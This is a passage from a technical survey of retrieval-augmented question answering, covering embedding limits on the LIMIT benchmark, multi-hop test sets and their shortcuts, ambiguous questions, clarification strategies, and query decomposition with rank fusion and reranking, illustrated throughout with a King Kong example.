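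Weller and colleagues blamed these scores mainly on the number of dimensions, but later work suggests another cause. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that five dimensions are enough to represent every right pair in LIMIT if the margin can be arbitrarily small. This result has limited practical value, because margins that small require extremely precise numbers.

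Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They kept the document vectors from two real embedding models and calculated a vector for each LIMIT query directly from its right answer. The calculated vectors retrieved the right pair of documents every time. When one of the models, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, produced the query vectors from the text of the queries, recall was only 1.5%.

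Training on 700 of the queries hardly helped with the other 300. The model retrieved the right pair for all 700 training queries, but its recall on the rest was 6.8%. Wikum and colleagues found a similar gap on most of the 19 other test sets they tried. The document vectors usually allow a good search, but the model struggles to turn the question into the right query vector.

### What this means for a question that needs two particular documents

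The theorem rules out very little for such a question. It shows that some sets must be unreachable when there are too many, but not which ones, and pairs require few dimensions. LIMIT is also an extreme case. Each of its queries shares one of its two documents with about 85 other queries, whereas the average number of such queries in HotpotQA is well below one. The number of dimensions could matter more for queries that combine many conditions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs a family of queries for which single vectors would have to be exponentially large, but several vectors per text would not.

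On multi-step questions, a missing bridge entity makes a system keep finding only one of the needed documents, just as the geometric limit does. This pattern is therefore poor evidence of the geometric limit on such questions, though advice quoted in VentureBeat's *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search* treats it as a clear sign.

BM25's success on LIMIT doesn't carry over to these questions either. Every LIMIT query contains the exact word that appears in the right profiles, and when Weller and colleagues replaced those words with synonyms in the small version, BM25's score fell by 89%. The reviews of *Bad Taste* likewise share no distinctive word with the King Kong question. In Mo and colleagues' test on MuSiQue, keyword retrieval led to almost the same share of correct answers (51.9%) as dense retrieval (51.2%).

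A query vector that returns all three passages for the King Kong question very probably exists. But to produce it from the question, the embedding model would already have to encode the facts that Jackson directed the film and that *Bad Taste* was his first film, which are a large part of the answer.

This is harder to learn because a small change in wording, such as replacing "2005" with "1933", can change every passage a question needs. Wikum and colleagues constructed an artificial task with this property. A small neural network can represent a perfect solution, but they proved that any method that learns only from averages over its training examples needs exponentially many steps to do better than chance.

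### Test sets and their shortcuts

Most studies of multi-step questions use three test sets based on Wikipedia. For HotpotQA (2018), crowd workers read two related Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, and marked the sentences that supported the answer. 2WikiMultihopQA (2020) contains questions generated from templates and a database of facts. In Bacellar's sample, 48% of these questions were comparisons, which name both entities and so have no hidden bridge entity.

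MuSiQue (2022) joins existing single-step questions so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Each question therefore comes with its sub-questions, their answers and the passages that contain those answers. Of the 2,417 questions that Mo and colleagues used, 1,252 have two steps, 760 have three and 405 have four.

A model can sometimes answer a question built from two passages using only one of them. Take the question "In what year did the first film by the director of the 2005 *King Kong* come out?" If only one of the supplied passages mentions a first film, a model can answer "1987" without finding out who directed *King Kong*. Researchers call this disconnected reasoning. The MuSiQue dataset excludes many questions that allow it, but models can still answer some of the remaining ones with a step missing. When a classifier flagged one step as lacking its fact in the retrieved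 passages, Mo and colleagues' system still got 52.9% of the answers right, against 68.7% when it flagged none. Some of those correct answers may not reflect disconnected reasoning, because the classifier was wrong about one time in five and the model may have known some of the facts from training.

In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much such shortcuts contribute to scores. They split up the evidence so that a model never saw all of it together, then divided the model's score by its normal score. On MultiHop-RAG, a set of 2,556 questions about news articles, models kept up to 96.7% of their normal score, so a system can do well on that test without connecting the steps.

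Liu and colleagues then generated questions that were meant to block shortcuts and to need facts missing from the collection. Their procedure, applied to two existing document collections, had four stages:

1. A language model extracted topics from the collection, and software gathered up to 200 recent news and research articles on each.
2. Llama 3.3 70B wrote questions from groups of two to six pieces of text, at least one of which came from the new articles.
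3. The software searched the original collection with each question and kept the question only if a language model judged that the top ten results could not answer it.
4. Language models removed questions that did not need the intended number of steps or had poor answers.

This left 3,048 questions, which Liu and colleagues call CRUMQs. Because the original collection lacks at least one needed fact, a system should normally decline to answer or point out the gap. Systems using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave acceptable responses to 23% to 28% of these questions. On questions from UAEval4RAG, an earlier method of generating unanswerable questions, the range was 28% to 67%. Acceptable responses became less common as the number of steps increased.

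The new questions allowed far fewer shortcuts. Even when models received all the evidence, including the new articles, their best score was 31.9 out of 100, compared with 84.4 on MultiHop-RAG. With the evidence split up, they kept at most 23.6% of their normal score. The low scores may partly reflect flawed questions, since language models did most of the writing and checking, and Liu and colleagues reviewed only a subset by hand. Without the new articles, the three systems still answered 12% to 19% of the questions correctly, which Liu and colleagues attribute to knowledge from training.

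## Why underspecified questions go wrong, and whether to ask or to cover every reading

If the King Kong question doesn't include a year, the system can find every passage it needs about one film and still answer about a film the asker didn't mean.

Underspecified questions are common. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 Google queries from Natural Questions. In the two parts of the dataset they checked most closely, over half of the questions had more than one answer. The ambiguity is often not obvious from the wording. A question about when the first Harry Potter film came out looks clear, but the film premiered in London on November 4, 2001, and opened in cinemas on November 16.

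### What a question can leave out

| What is missing | In the King Kong question | In other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Which person or thing | The film of 1933, 1976 or 2005 | The career statistics of Clay Matthews, a name two football players share |
| Which time or place | Reviews at the time or the film's later reputation, at home or abroad | The release date of "the new season" of a series |
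| Which standard of judgment | Critics' opinions or ticket sales; first feature or first short film | The number of episodes in a season, with or without a special |
| How broad an answer | A one-line verdict or a survey of the reviews | A list of software, with or without a detailed comparison |

Many questions are ambiguous for reasons other than an unclear name. Min and colleagues classified 100 ambiguous questions and found that 23% left open which person or thing was meant. In 39%, it was unclear which event was meant, such as a television couple's informal or legal wedding. In 27%, it was unclear which property to report, as in a question about the number of episodes.

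People leave out similar details when they want a long report. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a search agent, a model that chooses what to search for. In 176 cases, a researcher's final question contained information missing from the first version. The missing information included a limit on scope, such as a period or population, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Some first versions lacked more than one of these.

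A question can have several right answers without being underspecified. "Who directed the 1933 *King Kong*?" has one meaning and two correct answers, Cooper and Schoedsack, and it would be odd to ask the user to choose between them. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) treats clear questions with open-ended answers as a separate category. It also separates ambiguity that shows in the wording, as in "Who won?", from ambiguity that takes knowledge to notice. Without the year, the *King Kong* question is ambiguous in the second way, because one has to know that there are several films.

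Even a clear question can be hard to answer in full. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA*, give the example "Who has played midfielder for Argentina?", which has 98 correct answers. On a set of questions with many answers, they had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model read 200 passages one at a time and list every candidate answer. The model found 70% of the correct answers, but only 10% of the answers it listed were correct. Checking each candidate against further passages raised the second figure to 31% but lowered the first to 60%. A system that tries to cover every reading of an ambiguous question faces the same trade-off between finding more correct answers and listing fewer wrong ones.

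### Two ways to get it wrong

*MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025) describes two typical failures. In one, the system picks one reading without mentioning the others. It might take *King Kong* to mean Jackson's film and answer that *Bad Taste* received mixed reviews and later gained a cult following. Such an answer can be faithful and factual, but someone asking about the 1933 film would learn nothing about *Grass*. Some systems choose a reading before they search, by adding a guessed detail to the query.

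In the other failure, the search returns passages about several readings and the model merges them. It might write, "Peter Jackson's first film, *Grass*, impressed *The New York Times*, but *Time Out* did not think it worth watching." Each part has a source, but the sources are about different directors, so the combined statement is false. Passages that contain "the director" or "his first film" without a name probably make this mistake more likely.

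To measure the effect of ambiguity, Ji compared results on 200 ambiguous and 200 clear questions:

| | Clear | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of short answers | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| Hallucination rate of long answers | 49.2% | 58.7% |
| Claim recall (share of reference claims that the long answer contains) | 12.4% | 9.1% |

A hallucination here is a claim that the retrieved material neither supports nor contradicts, so some hallucinations may be true. All three scores got worse, as expected if both failures occurred, but Ji does not report how often each one occurred.

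The comparison is weak evidence that ambiguity was the cause. Two annotators confirmed that the ambiguous questions were ambiguous, but Ji calls the clear set "matched" in one place and "random" in another and describes no method of matching, so the clear questions may have been easier. With 200 questions in each set, the 5.9-point gap in accuracy could also be due to chance. Ji built the suite for systems that search charts, photographs, slides and scanned pages as well as text, although 184 of the 200 ambiguous questions are text-only.

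Wen and colleagues avoided the matching problem by comparing each question with a vaguer version. They took research questions from three existing test sets and had a language model remove details or make them less specific, for example by replacing the name of a drug class with "pain relievers". After checking the vaguer questions by hand, they gave both versions to three search agents and scored the long answers on how well they met the needs stated in the complete question.

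Removing the scope or blurring technical terms lowered the scores significantly for most agents and test sets. Removing preferences usually had a smaller effect. An agent can score lower without making a mistake, since a sensible answer to a broad question can still miss what a particular user needed.

Wen and colleagues, unlike Ji, found no significant increase in hallucination. They measured the share of cited documents that supported the claims citing them. Even with every kind of detail missing, this share fell by only 2.1 percentage points for an agent using GPT-5.4 and rose by 0.5 points for the DR Tulu agent.

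The two results may be compatible. Wen and colleagues checked only claims with citations, so they would have missed unsupported claims that had none. Their agents could also search repeatedly, so an agent could settle on one reading and collect good evidence for it. Its answer would then be as well supported as before but miss what the user needed. A system that puts passages on several readings into one prompt has more opportunity to merge those readings.

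When details were missing, the agents' queries contained fewer words from the user's question and more words that had not appeared in the question, earlier queries or retrieved documents. Wen and colleagues suspect that these new words came from what the models had learned in training. The agents also found more new documents but made no greater use of them in later queries.

### Questions that are both ambiguous and multi-step

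The King Kong question combines ambiguity with several steps, and few test sets do. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPAMBIGQA*, generated 3,600 multi-step questions, half of which contain an ambiguous name:

1. They collected names shared by several things, such as the film title *Heat*, from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages.
2. Software assembled a plan of two to eight steps, for example to find a film's cast and then the films that its members directed. It ran the plan on Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, once for each thing with that name.
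3. A language model turned the plan into a question, and further checks removed unnatural questions and those that did not fit their answers.

The resulting ambiguous questions have 3.3 readings on average. One asks which films were directed by a cast member of *City of God*, and the 2002 and 2011 films with that title lead to different lists. The instructions for the people who checked the data include another example, which asks which actors from *King Kong* later starred in superhero movies. The answer is Andy Serkis for the 2005 version, Jeff Bridges for the 1976 version, and nobody for the 1933 version.

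GPT-5, the strongest of the ten models tested, could run unlimited Wikipedia searches. In the table, precision is the share of its answers that were correct, and recall is the share of all the correct answers that it gave.

| GPT-5 on | Precision | Recall | Exactly the right set of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear questions | 0.93 | 0.71 | 21% |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.91 | 0.48 | 13% |
| Ambiguous questions, with a step to disambiguate them first | 0.90 | 0.61 | 18% |

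We would expect a model that leaves out readings to have high precision and low recall. If an ambiguous question had 3.3 readings, each with the same number of answers, a perfect answer to one reading would have a precision of 1 and a recall of about 0.3. GPT-5's recall was higher, so it often covered more than one reading. Asked which actors in *The Island* had received Academy Award nominations, GPT-4o-mini considered only the 2005 film, while GPT-5 answered separately for the 2005 and 1980 films.

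The clear questions in this comparison are different questions from the ambiguous ones, but they need more steps on average (4.3 against 3.7), so the number of steps is unlikely to explain the lower recall on ambiguous questions.

In the extra step in the last row, GPT-5 worked out the possible readings itself and expanded the question before answering. This raised recall by 13 points on ambiguous questions and 3 points on clear ones. Ji and colleagues did not supply a correct list of readings, so the result doesn't show how much one would help. Even with one, finding the evidence would probably remain difficult, since 71% of GPT-5's failures involved answers that were missing from the retrieved documents.

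### Asking the user

One remedy is to ask the user which reading they mean. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) made an early case for this and supplied 5,653 ambiguous questions, each paired with a clarifying question. Once the user picks a reading, the system has fewer passages to find. A full answer about one *King Kong* needs three passages instead of nine, so the search is much less likely to miss one.

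But systems rarely ask for clarification. In the test by Wen and colleagues, the agents most often showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, these answers lost more quality than those of agents that had noticed nothing, perhaps because agents notice mainly the more serious gaps.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognize ambiguity but seldom ask about it, so failing to notice ambiguity only partly explains why underspecified questions go wrong. In *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024), a RAG system using GPT-4o handled only 17% of underspecified requests acceptably on one document collection. One such request was "Is a pet allowed?", which leaves out the place. Declining, asking for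 details and covering several perspectives all counted as acceptable. The same system responded acceptably to 81% of requests whose answers were missing from the collection.

Telling a model to ask for clarification when necessary can make it ask too often. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) built a dataset of 3,892 conversations to teach a model when to ask. In 821 of them, the last question looks ambiguous but is clear from what came before, such as "What are their capabilities?" right after an answer about bots. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Granite model on most of the data and compared it with larger models that were only given instructions.

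| Model | Ambiguous questions recognized | Clear but ambiguous-looking questions recognized as clear | Accuracy on all test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, fine-tuned | 91.3% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 92.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 48.1% | 73.1% |

GPT-4o missed about half of the ambiguous questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol would have asked users for unnecessary clarification on about half of the questions that only looked ambiguous. Removing examples of this second kind from the training data reduced another small Granite model's accuracy on such questions from 87.3% to 35.4%.

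The fine-tuned model can run before the search, with only the conversation as input, and again afterward, with the retrieved passages added. The second run can catch ambiguity that appears only in the passages. For example, a user who specifies the 1976 *King Kong* may not know that Guillermin has two candidates for a first film.

He and colleagues trained the model to respond in one of three ways, depending on the number of options:

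- With two or three options, it gives a brief answer for each and asks which one the user means.
- With four to eight, it lists the options without answers and asks.
- With more than eight, or no definite list, it asks an open question, such as "Which American poet are you referring to?"

When the fine-tuned model correctly recognized an ambiguous question, its reply included 86% of the reference options on average, compared with 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The fine-tuned model may do worse on real users' questions, because the test conversations were made the same way as the training data. The other small Granite model kept its lead in two new fields, though, with accuracies of 92.6% in banking and 90.2% in telecommunications. He and colleagues tested when the models asked and which options they offered, but not whether the final answers improved.

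### Answering every reading

The other remedy is to cover every reading at once, which spares the user an extra exchange. Min and colleagues argued that giving a complete answer right away is better than prolonging the search with a clarifying question. Their task was to find every plausible answer and pair each with a version of the question that has only that answer.

Such a list may still leave the user confused. In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) give the example "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" It has two answers because a revolution that year replaced one ruler with another, but a list of names leaves out the revolution. They therefore had trained annotators write long answers, averaging 65 words, to 6,316 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. Each long answer had to include all the short answers, explain why there were several and how they were related, be well written,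 and be based on Wikipedia.

One test of a long answer is whether a reader could use it to answer every reading of the question. Stelmakh and colleagues automated this test by extracting a short answer for each reading from the long answer and comparing it with the reference. But they excluded 417 questions with more than six readings from ASQA, because so many readings would be hard to cover in one coherent answer. ASQA scores are therefore little evidence of how well a system handles questions with dozens of readings.

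*Tree of Clarifications* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses GPT-3 for this task. The system retrieves over 200 Wikipedia passages and puts the most relevant ones into a prompt, and GPT-3 then writes more specific versions of the question, with answers. The system treats each version as a new question, reranks the passages for it and tries to split it again. For the King Kong question, the first split might separate the three films, and the next might separate Guillermin's two candidates.

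The splitting normally stops at ten valid versions or at a set depth. As it splits the question, the model discards versions whose answers could not answer the original. If someone asks who will host the 2022 World Cup, for example, a version about the 2018 host has a correct answer but is irrelevant. The model then writes one long answer from the remaining versions and their passages.

On ASQA, GPT-3 alone scored 24.2 out of 100 for correct short answers. One round of retrieval and splitting raised the score to 31.1, which was most of the total gain, but the same round without retrieval reached only 25.6. Further splitting brought the score to 32.4, and discarding irrelevant versions of the question brought it to 33.7. Discarding removed about two-thirds of the 12,838 versions and raised the accuracy of the attached answers from 40.9 to 59.3.

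The method needs up to 20 calls to the model per question. It also has no separate test for ambiguity, so it tries to split clear questions too and often produces duplicate or irrelevant versions. Kim and colleagues suggest treating a question as clear if no split survives.

### Which remedy costs the user more

The choice depends largely on how long the answer for each reading is. Suppose a question has n readings and the answer for each takes time t to read. Covering them all costs a user who wants only one an extra (n − 1) × t. Asking costs the time r that it takes to read the clarifying question, reply and wait. Asking is therefore cheaper when

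r < (n − 1) × t

If a full account of each *King Kong* director's first film takes a minute to read, covering all three wastes two minutes for a user who wants only one, so a clarifying question that takes 20 seconds is better. If the question is just which year each film came out, three short answers take a few seconds to read, so asking wastes time. Many questions in AmbigQA can be answered this briefly, as He and colleagues point out. One asks who took control of the Italian government in 1922, and a single sentence can name both Mussolini and the Fascists.

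The formula assumes that the user wants one reading and can say which. Someone who doesn't know there are three films may want to hear about all of them, and someone new to a field may not understand the options. Covering every reading is then more useful, even if it takes longer. But it requires more evidence, and a longer answer has more places where it can be wrong.

A system can also answer only the most likely reading and say so. If that reading is right with probability p, and the user needs time R to notice a wrong guess and repeat the request, the expected time lost is (1 − p) × R. With p = 0.9 and R = 1 minute, this is 6 seconds, less than the 20 seconds a clarifying question takes. With R = 10 minutes, it is a minute, so asking is faster. R tends to be high for long reports because, as Wen and colleagues note, users may discover the mismatch only after reading the whole report,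 and then have to work out what was missing and search again.

For the King Kong question, the first of He and colleagues' three patterns is a reasonable compromise. The system can give one sentence on the reception of each director's first film and then ask which film the user wants to read about in full. But it has to find some evidence for all three films before asking.

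## Splitting a question into sub-questions

Even after a system has identified which *King Kong* the user means, it still has to find reviews of a film that the question doesn't name. To address this, decomposition splits the question into sub-questions and runs a separate search for each. "How did critics receive *Bad Taste*?" contains the title that appears in the reviews, so an ordinary retriever can find them. But the system can write that sub-question only after it has found that title, and decomposition methods differ mainly in how they deal with this. The first examples below assume that the user means the 2005 film.

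### All sub-questions at once

The simplest method writes every sub-question before the first search:

1. A language model splits the question into sub-questions.
2. The retriever searches with the original question and with each sub-question.
3. Software merges the results, removes duplicates and keeps the best k passages.
4. The generator answers the original question from those passages.

Splitting works for comparisons because they usually name the things to compare. "Did critics prefer *Grass* or *Bad Taste*?" splits into two questions, one about each film's reviews. Neither search depends on the other's result, so both can run at the same time. Each query vector only has to be close to one film's reviews.

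The King Kong question is a chain, in which each step depends on the one before. The model might split it into "Who directed the 2005 *King Kong*?", "What was the director's first film?" and "How did critics receive that film?" Only the first contains a name, and the other two match passages about any director or any film. The model may fill in Jackson's name from its training, but then the search depends on an unchecked guess.

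### One sub-question at a time

For a chain, the system can wait for each answer before it writes the next sub-question:

1. The model reads the original question and the answers so far, and writes the next sub-question.
2. The retriever searches with that sub-question.
3. The model answers it from the retrieved passages.
4. The system repeats these steps until the model judges that it can answer the original question, or until it reaches a set limit.

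| Round | Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who directed the 2005 *King Kong*? | Peter Jackson |
| 2 | What was Peter Jackson's first film? | *Bad Taste* |
| 3 | How did critics receive *Bad Taste*? | Mixed reviews, later a cult following |

When sub-questions are answered in order, each answer supplies the name that the next search needs. This is slower because each search has to wait for the previous answer, and waiting doesn't help with comparison questions.

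In self-ask, an early splitting method that Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model writes follow-up questions and answers them before it answers the main one. In IRCoT, which Trivedi and colleagues published in 2023, the model writes a sentence of reasoning instead of an explicit sub-question. The system searches with that sentence and adds the new passages to the prompt before the model continues. Both methods need only a prompt. For *RQ-RAG* (2024), Chan, Xu and colleagues instead trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to either rewrite a query, split it, resolve an ambiguity or answer at each step. It averaged 49.7 out of 100 on three multi-step test sets, compared with 27.1 for a model trained on the same data without these steps.

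### Trees and graphs

If the user has not said which *King Kong* they mean, the question needs both methods. It splits at once into three questions, one per film, and each of these is a chain of three steps. A system can handle such a mixture by building a tree:

1. Search with the question and try to answer it from the passages.
2. If the passages support an answer, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the question into parts and work out which parts need the answer to another.
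4. Apply the same procedure to each part, filling in earlier answers where a part needs them.
5. Combine the answers to the parts.

For the King Kong question, the finished tree has three branches that end in up to nine searches. A graph also lets several later sub-questions use the same answer. For example, the title *Bad Taste* could be used in one search for reviews from the 1980s and in another for the film's later reputation.

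In *Reasoning in Trees* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model prepares each split by listing what the question asks for, what it names and what the search must find. The King Kong question asks for the reception and names *King Kong*, and the search must find the director and his first film. The model then chooses a parallel split, a sequential split or no split.

Hi-Q (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) splits a question into two parts and answers the first before searching for the second. Removing this ordering lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 64.3% to 62.5% on HotpotQA, from 45.0% to 34.2% on MuSiQue and from 64.5% to 44.5% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Splitting each question only once, without adjusting to what the searches found, lowered the share by about six percentage points on each dataset.

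Splitting can also find evidence that the original question misses. Among 279 MuSiQue questions that the system could not answer after its first search, the top five passages from that search contained all the evidence needed in 7.9% of cases. The top five passages from the sub-questions' searches did so in 42.7%. This comparison somewhat favors splitting, because it covers only questions on which the first search had already failed. But both figures are based on five passages, so the gain did not come from retrieving more text.

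### Merging the ranked lists

Several searches return several ranked lists, and the generator has room for only a few passages. A common way to merge the lists is reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher proposed in 2009. Each passage p receives the score

score(p) = Σ 1/(60 + rank of p)

where the sum runs over the lists that contain p. The constant 60 follows the original recommendation, according to *IteraSim RAG* (2026), which describes an assistant for engineering simulations. The formula uses ranks because similarity scores from different queries may not be comparable. A vague query can give every passage a middling score, while a precise one gives a few passages very high scores.

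Suppose a system has asked the three sub-questions in the table above and now merges their results for the final answer:

| Passage | Rank in list 1 | Rank in list 2 | Rank in list 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography of Peter Jackson | 5 | 2 | 9 | 1/65 + 1/62 + 1/69 = 0.046 |
| Plot summary of *Bad Taste* | not found | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.033 |
| Reviews of *Bad Taste* | not found | not found | 1 | 1/61 = 0.016 |

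The reviews come last, although they are the best result for the sub-question that matters most. With a constant as large as 60, a first-place passage scores only 1.6% more than a second-place one, so the score depends mostly on how many lists contain the passage. A passage that ranks 61st in two lists scores 2/121, slightly more than the 1/61 for a passage that ranks first in only one.

*MTRACE* (2025) counts this preference for passages that appear in several lists as an advantage. That makes sense when the lists come from different wordings of one question, since agreement between them is a sign of relevance. But sub-questions ask for different things, so a passage that answers one won't necessarily appear in the results for the others. Reserving a few places for each sub-question would avoid this problem.

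Adding up similarity scores can also work better than adding reciprocal ranks. *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on searches for a document that meets up to ten conditions. With a language model choosing the splits, adding scores gave an average NDCG@10 of 0.685, against 0.657 for reciprocal rank fusion. All the similarity scores in a comparison came from the same model, which probably made adding them work better.

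### Reranking against the original question

Six queries with ten results each can return 60 passages, and perhaps ten of them reach the generator. Many of the 60 match a sub-question but don't help answer the original question. A search for "Who directed the 2005 *King Kong*?" may return several cast lists and production histories when one passage naming Jackson is enough. A reranker can remove the surplus by scoring each passage together with the original question.

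Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, tested which query a reranker should score results against. For each of 115 questions, they searched a company's support articles with the original and a rewritten version, then merged the two lists of results. When the reranker scored the merged list against the original question, the right article came first 29.6% of the time. Scoring it against the rewritten version lowered this to 15.7%, and two other ways of rewriting lowered it further. These were rewrites of whole questions, and a sub-question leaves out more of the original, so reranking everything against one sub-question would probably do even worse.

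Reranking passages against the original question can also underrate those needed for later steps in a chain. A reranker that compares the King Kong question with a review of *Bad Taste* is unlikely to rate the review highly unless it learned in training that the same person directed both films. Adding the answers found so far to the original question should help. *BridgeRAG* does something similar by ranking second-step passages against both the question and the bridge passage.

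Some questions work better if the search uses the whole question and the reranker uses its parts instead. In a search for a low-budget New Zealand horror comedy from 1987 about aliens, all the conditions describe one film, and together they identify it far better than any one alone. A sub-question about horror comedies would match thousands of films. In Yin and colleagues' test, splitting queries with four or more conditions before the first search lowered NDCG@10 by 1.6 to 4.3 points out of 100. Searching with the whole query and then reranking the results against its parts raised the score by 3.9 to 7.6 points over ordinary reranking, though the reranking took twice as long.

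### How much splitting and reranking add

Ammann and colleagues tested splitting and reranking separately and together. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote up to five sub-questions at once, and the system searched with these and the original question. A reranker then scored the merged passages against the original question and kept ten. The version that used splitting without reranking merged the passages by similarity score.

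They scored retrieval on MultiHop-RAG's news questions by MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank). Each question scores 1 divided by the rank of the first needed passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten, and MRR@10 is the average of these scores. If the first needed passage is at rank 1 for one question, rank 4 for another and outside the top ten for a third, MRR@10 is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.42.

On HotpotQA, they scored answers by F1, which combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and recall R, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer:

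F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

If the reference is "Peter Jackson" and the system answers "director Peter Jackson", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The table gives F1 out of 100.

| System | MRR@10 | At least one needed passage in the top ten | F1 | Retrieval time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.464 | 78.1% | 31.3 | 0.03 s |
| Splitting | 0.498 | 81.0% | 32.3 | 16.7 s |
| Reranking | 0.574 | 78.1% | 32.9 | 0.88 s |
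| Both | 0.635 | 87.2% | 35.0 | 18.9 s |

Ammann and colleagues report relative gains of 36.7% in MRR@10 and 11.6% in F1 from the first row to the last. In absolute terms, F1 rose by only 3.7 points. Reranking alone produced almost two-thirds of the gain in MRR@10, and splitting alone produced a fifth, so combining them added more than the sum of their separate gains. This fits the idea that splitting brings in useful passages along with many useless ones, which the reranker then removes.

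It is somewhat unclear how much of the combined gain comes from splitting, because the reranker could choose from as many as 60 passages with splitting but at most 20 without it. A fairer comparison would have given the reranker the top 60 results for the original question.

MRR@10 also depends only on the rank of the first needed passage, so it doesn't measure whether the system found the second, which is the one that searches for multi-step questions usually miss. Mean average precision, which counts every needed passage, rose from 0.217 to 0.322 on MultiHop-RAG. But on HotpotQA, the full system matched the marked supporting sentences slightly less well overall than the plain system did.

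Retrieval took about 600 times as long as in the plain system, almost entirely because the language model had to write the sub-questions. A smaller or faster model would reduce the delay, and storing the sub-questions would remove most of it for repeated questions.

### Sub-questions that change the meaning

A sub-question can be clear and easy to answer but wrong for the original question. Shi and colleagues give the example of a HotpotQA question about the home city of the author of a novel about a roe deer. Self-ask correctly identified the author as Felix Salten, who wrote *Bambi*. But its next sub-question was where Salten was born, which led to the answer Pest instead of Vienna. The King Kong question would fail in the same way if a sub-question about how a film was received became one about how much it earned.

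Splitting can therefore make answers worse if the model writes poor sub-questions. In the same study, plain splitting raised GPT-4o-mini's average F1 on three multi-step test sets from 45.8 to 51.5, but lowered the average F1 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 48.0 to 43.4. Differences between the models may not fully explain these opposite results, because Shi and colleagues took the GPT-4o-mini scores from an earlier paper and ran the Qwen tests themselves.

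Their own system generates five trees for each question and uses one with the most common shape, defined by its depth and number of sub-questions. With GPT-4o-mini, on 200 questions from each set, it scored 7.0 points higher in F1 than the best earlier method and gave 6.0 percentage points more exactly correct answers. Voting on the shape contributed little of this gain, since the Qwen version lost only 1.8 points of F1 without it. The vote compares only shapes, so two trees would count as the same even if one had a sub-question about Salten's birthplace and the other had one about his home city.

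Kim and colleagues' Hi-Q checks each pair of new sub-questions before searching with them. A language model judges whether answering both would answer the question they came from, and rewrites them if not. It rewrote 15% to 19% of the splits. Removing the check lowered F1 on MuSiQue only from 57.2 to 56.5, but F1 fell by a full point on four-step questions, where one bad split can affect several later ones.

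### Needless splits

Language models are poor at judging how many sub-questions a question needs. In Ammann and colleagues' test, the model wrote five sub-questions, the maximum, for 98.6% of HotpotQA questions, although two-thirds of these questions have only two supporting facts. The number of sub-questions did not correlate with the number of supporting facts. Each extra sub-question requires another search and adds passages that can distract the generator.

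Several newer systems therefore try the whole question first and split it only if that fails. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *D2F-ReAG*, have a language model rate the first attempt from 0 to 10 and split the question if the rating is 7 or lower. Their results on 2WikiMultihopQA show what this saves:

| | Answered without splitting | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as judged by a language model | 71.0% | 65.0% |
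| Time per question | 9.5 s | 73.5 s |
| Tokens per question | 2,267 | 13,321 |

The average time implies that the system split about a third of the questions. These were the questions it had failed on at first, and they were probably harder, so the difference in accuracy does not show that splitting made answers worse.

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same 300 questions both ways. Hi-Q answered 60.7% exactly right when it split only after a failed attempt and 57.3% when it always split. They also derived a rule for when to split. Let p be the chance that the retrieved passages are not enough, A the cost of a needless split and B the cost of stopping too early. Splitting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × A is below p × B, which gives

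p > A / (A + B)

If stopping too early does nine times as much harm as a needless split, the system should split whenever the probability that the question needs splitting is above 10%. Hi-Q splits when the model can't answer from the passages, without estimating this probability. Using a trained estimate instead took more model calls and did not improve accuracy.

Applying the rule requires looking at the passages, since the same question may need splitting in one collection but not in another. Adaptive-RAG, an earlier system, decides from the question alone whether to run several rounds of search. When Kim and colleagues trained it on MuSiQue, it chose several rounds for 959 of 1,000 questions and scored slightly lower than a system that always used several. This is a harsh test because every MuSiQue question has several steps. Such a system could gain more on a mixture of easy and hard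 questions.

### An early wrong answer

In a chain of sub-questions, one mistake can misdirect every search that follows. If the user means the 2005 film but the system answers the first sub-question with John Guillermin, it then searches for Guillermin's first feature film, finds *High Jinks in Society* and reports its reviews. The later searches work correctly, and the retrieved passages support the answer's claims about *High Jinks in Society*, so checking only the last step would not reveal the mistake.

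One defense is to reject answers that the model is unsure of. Jiao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PruneRAG*, calculate confidence from the probability P that the model gave each of the n tokens in its answer:

confidence = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(1/n)

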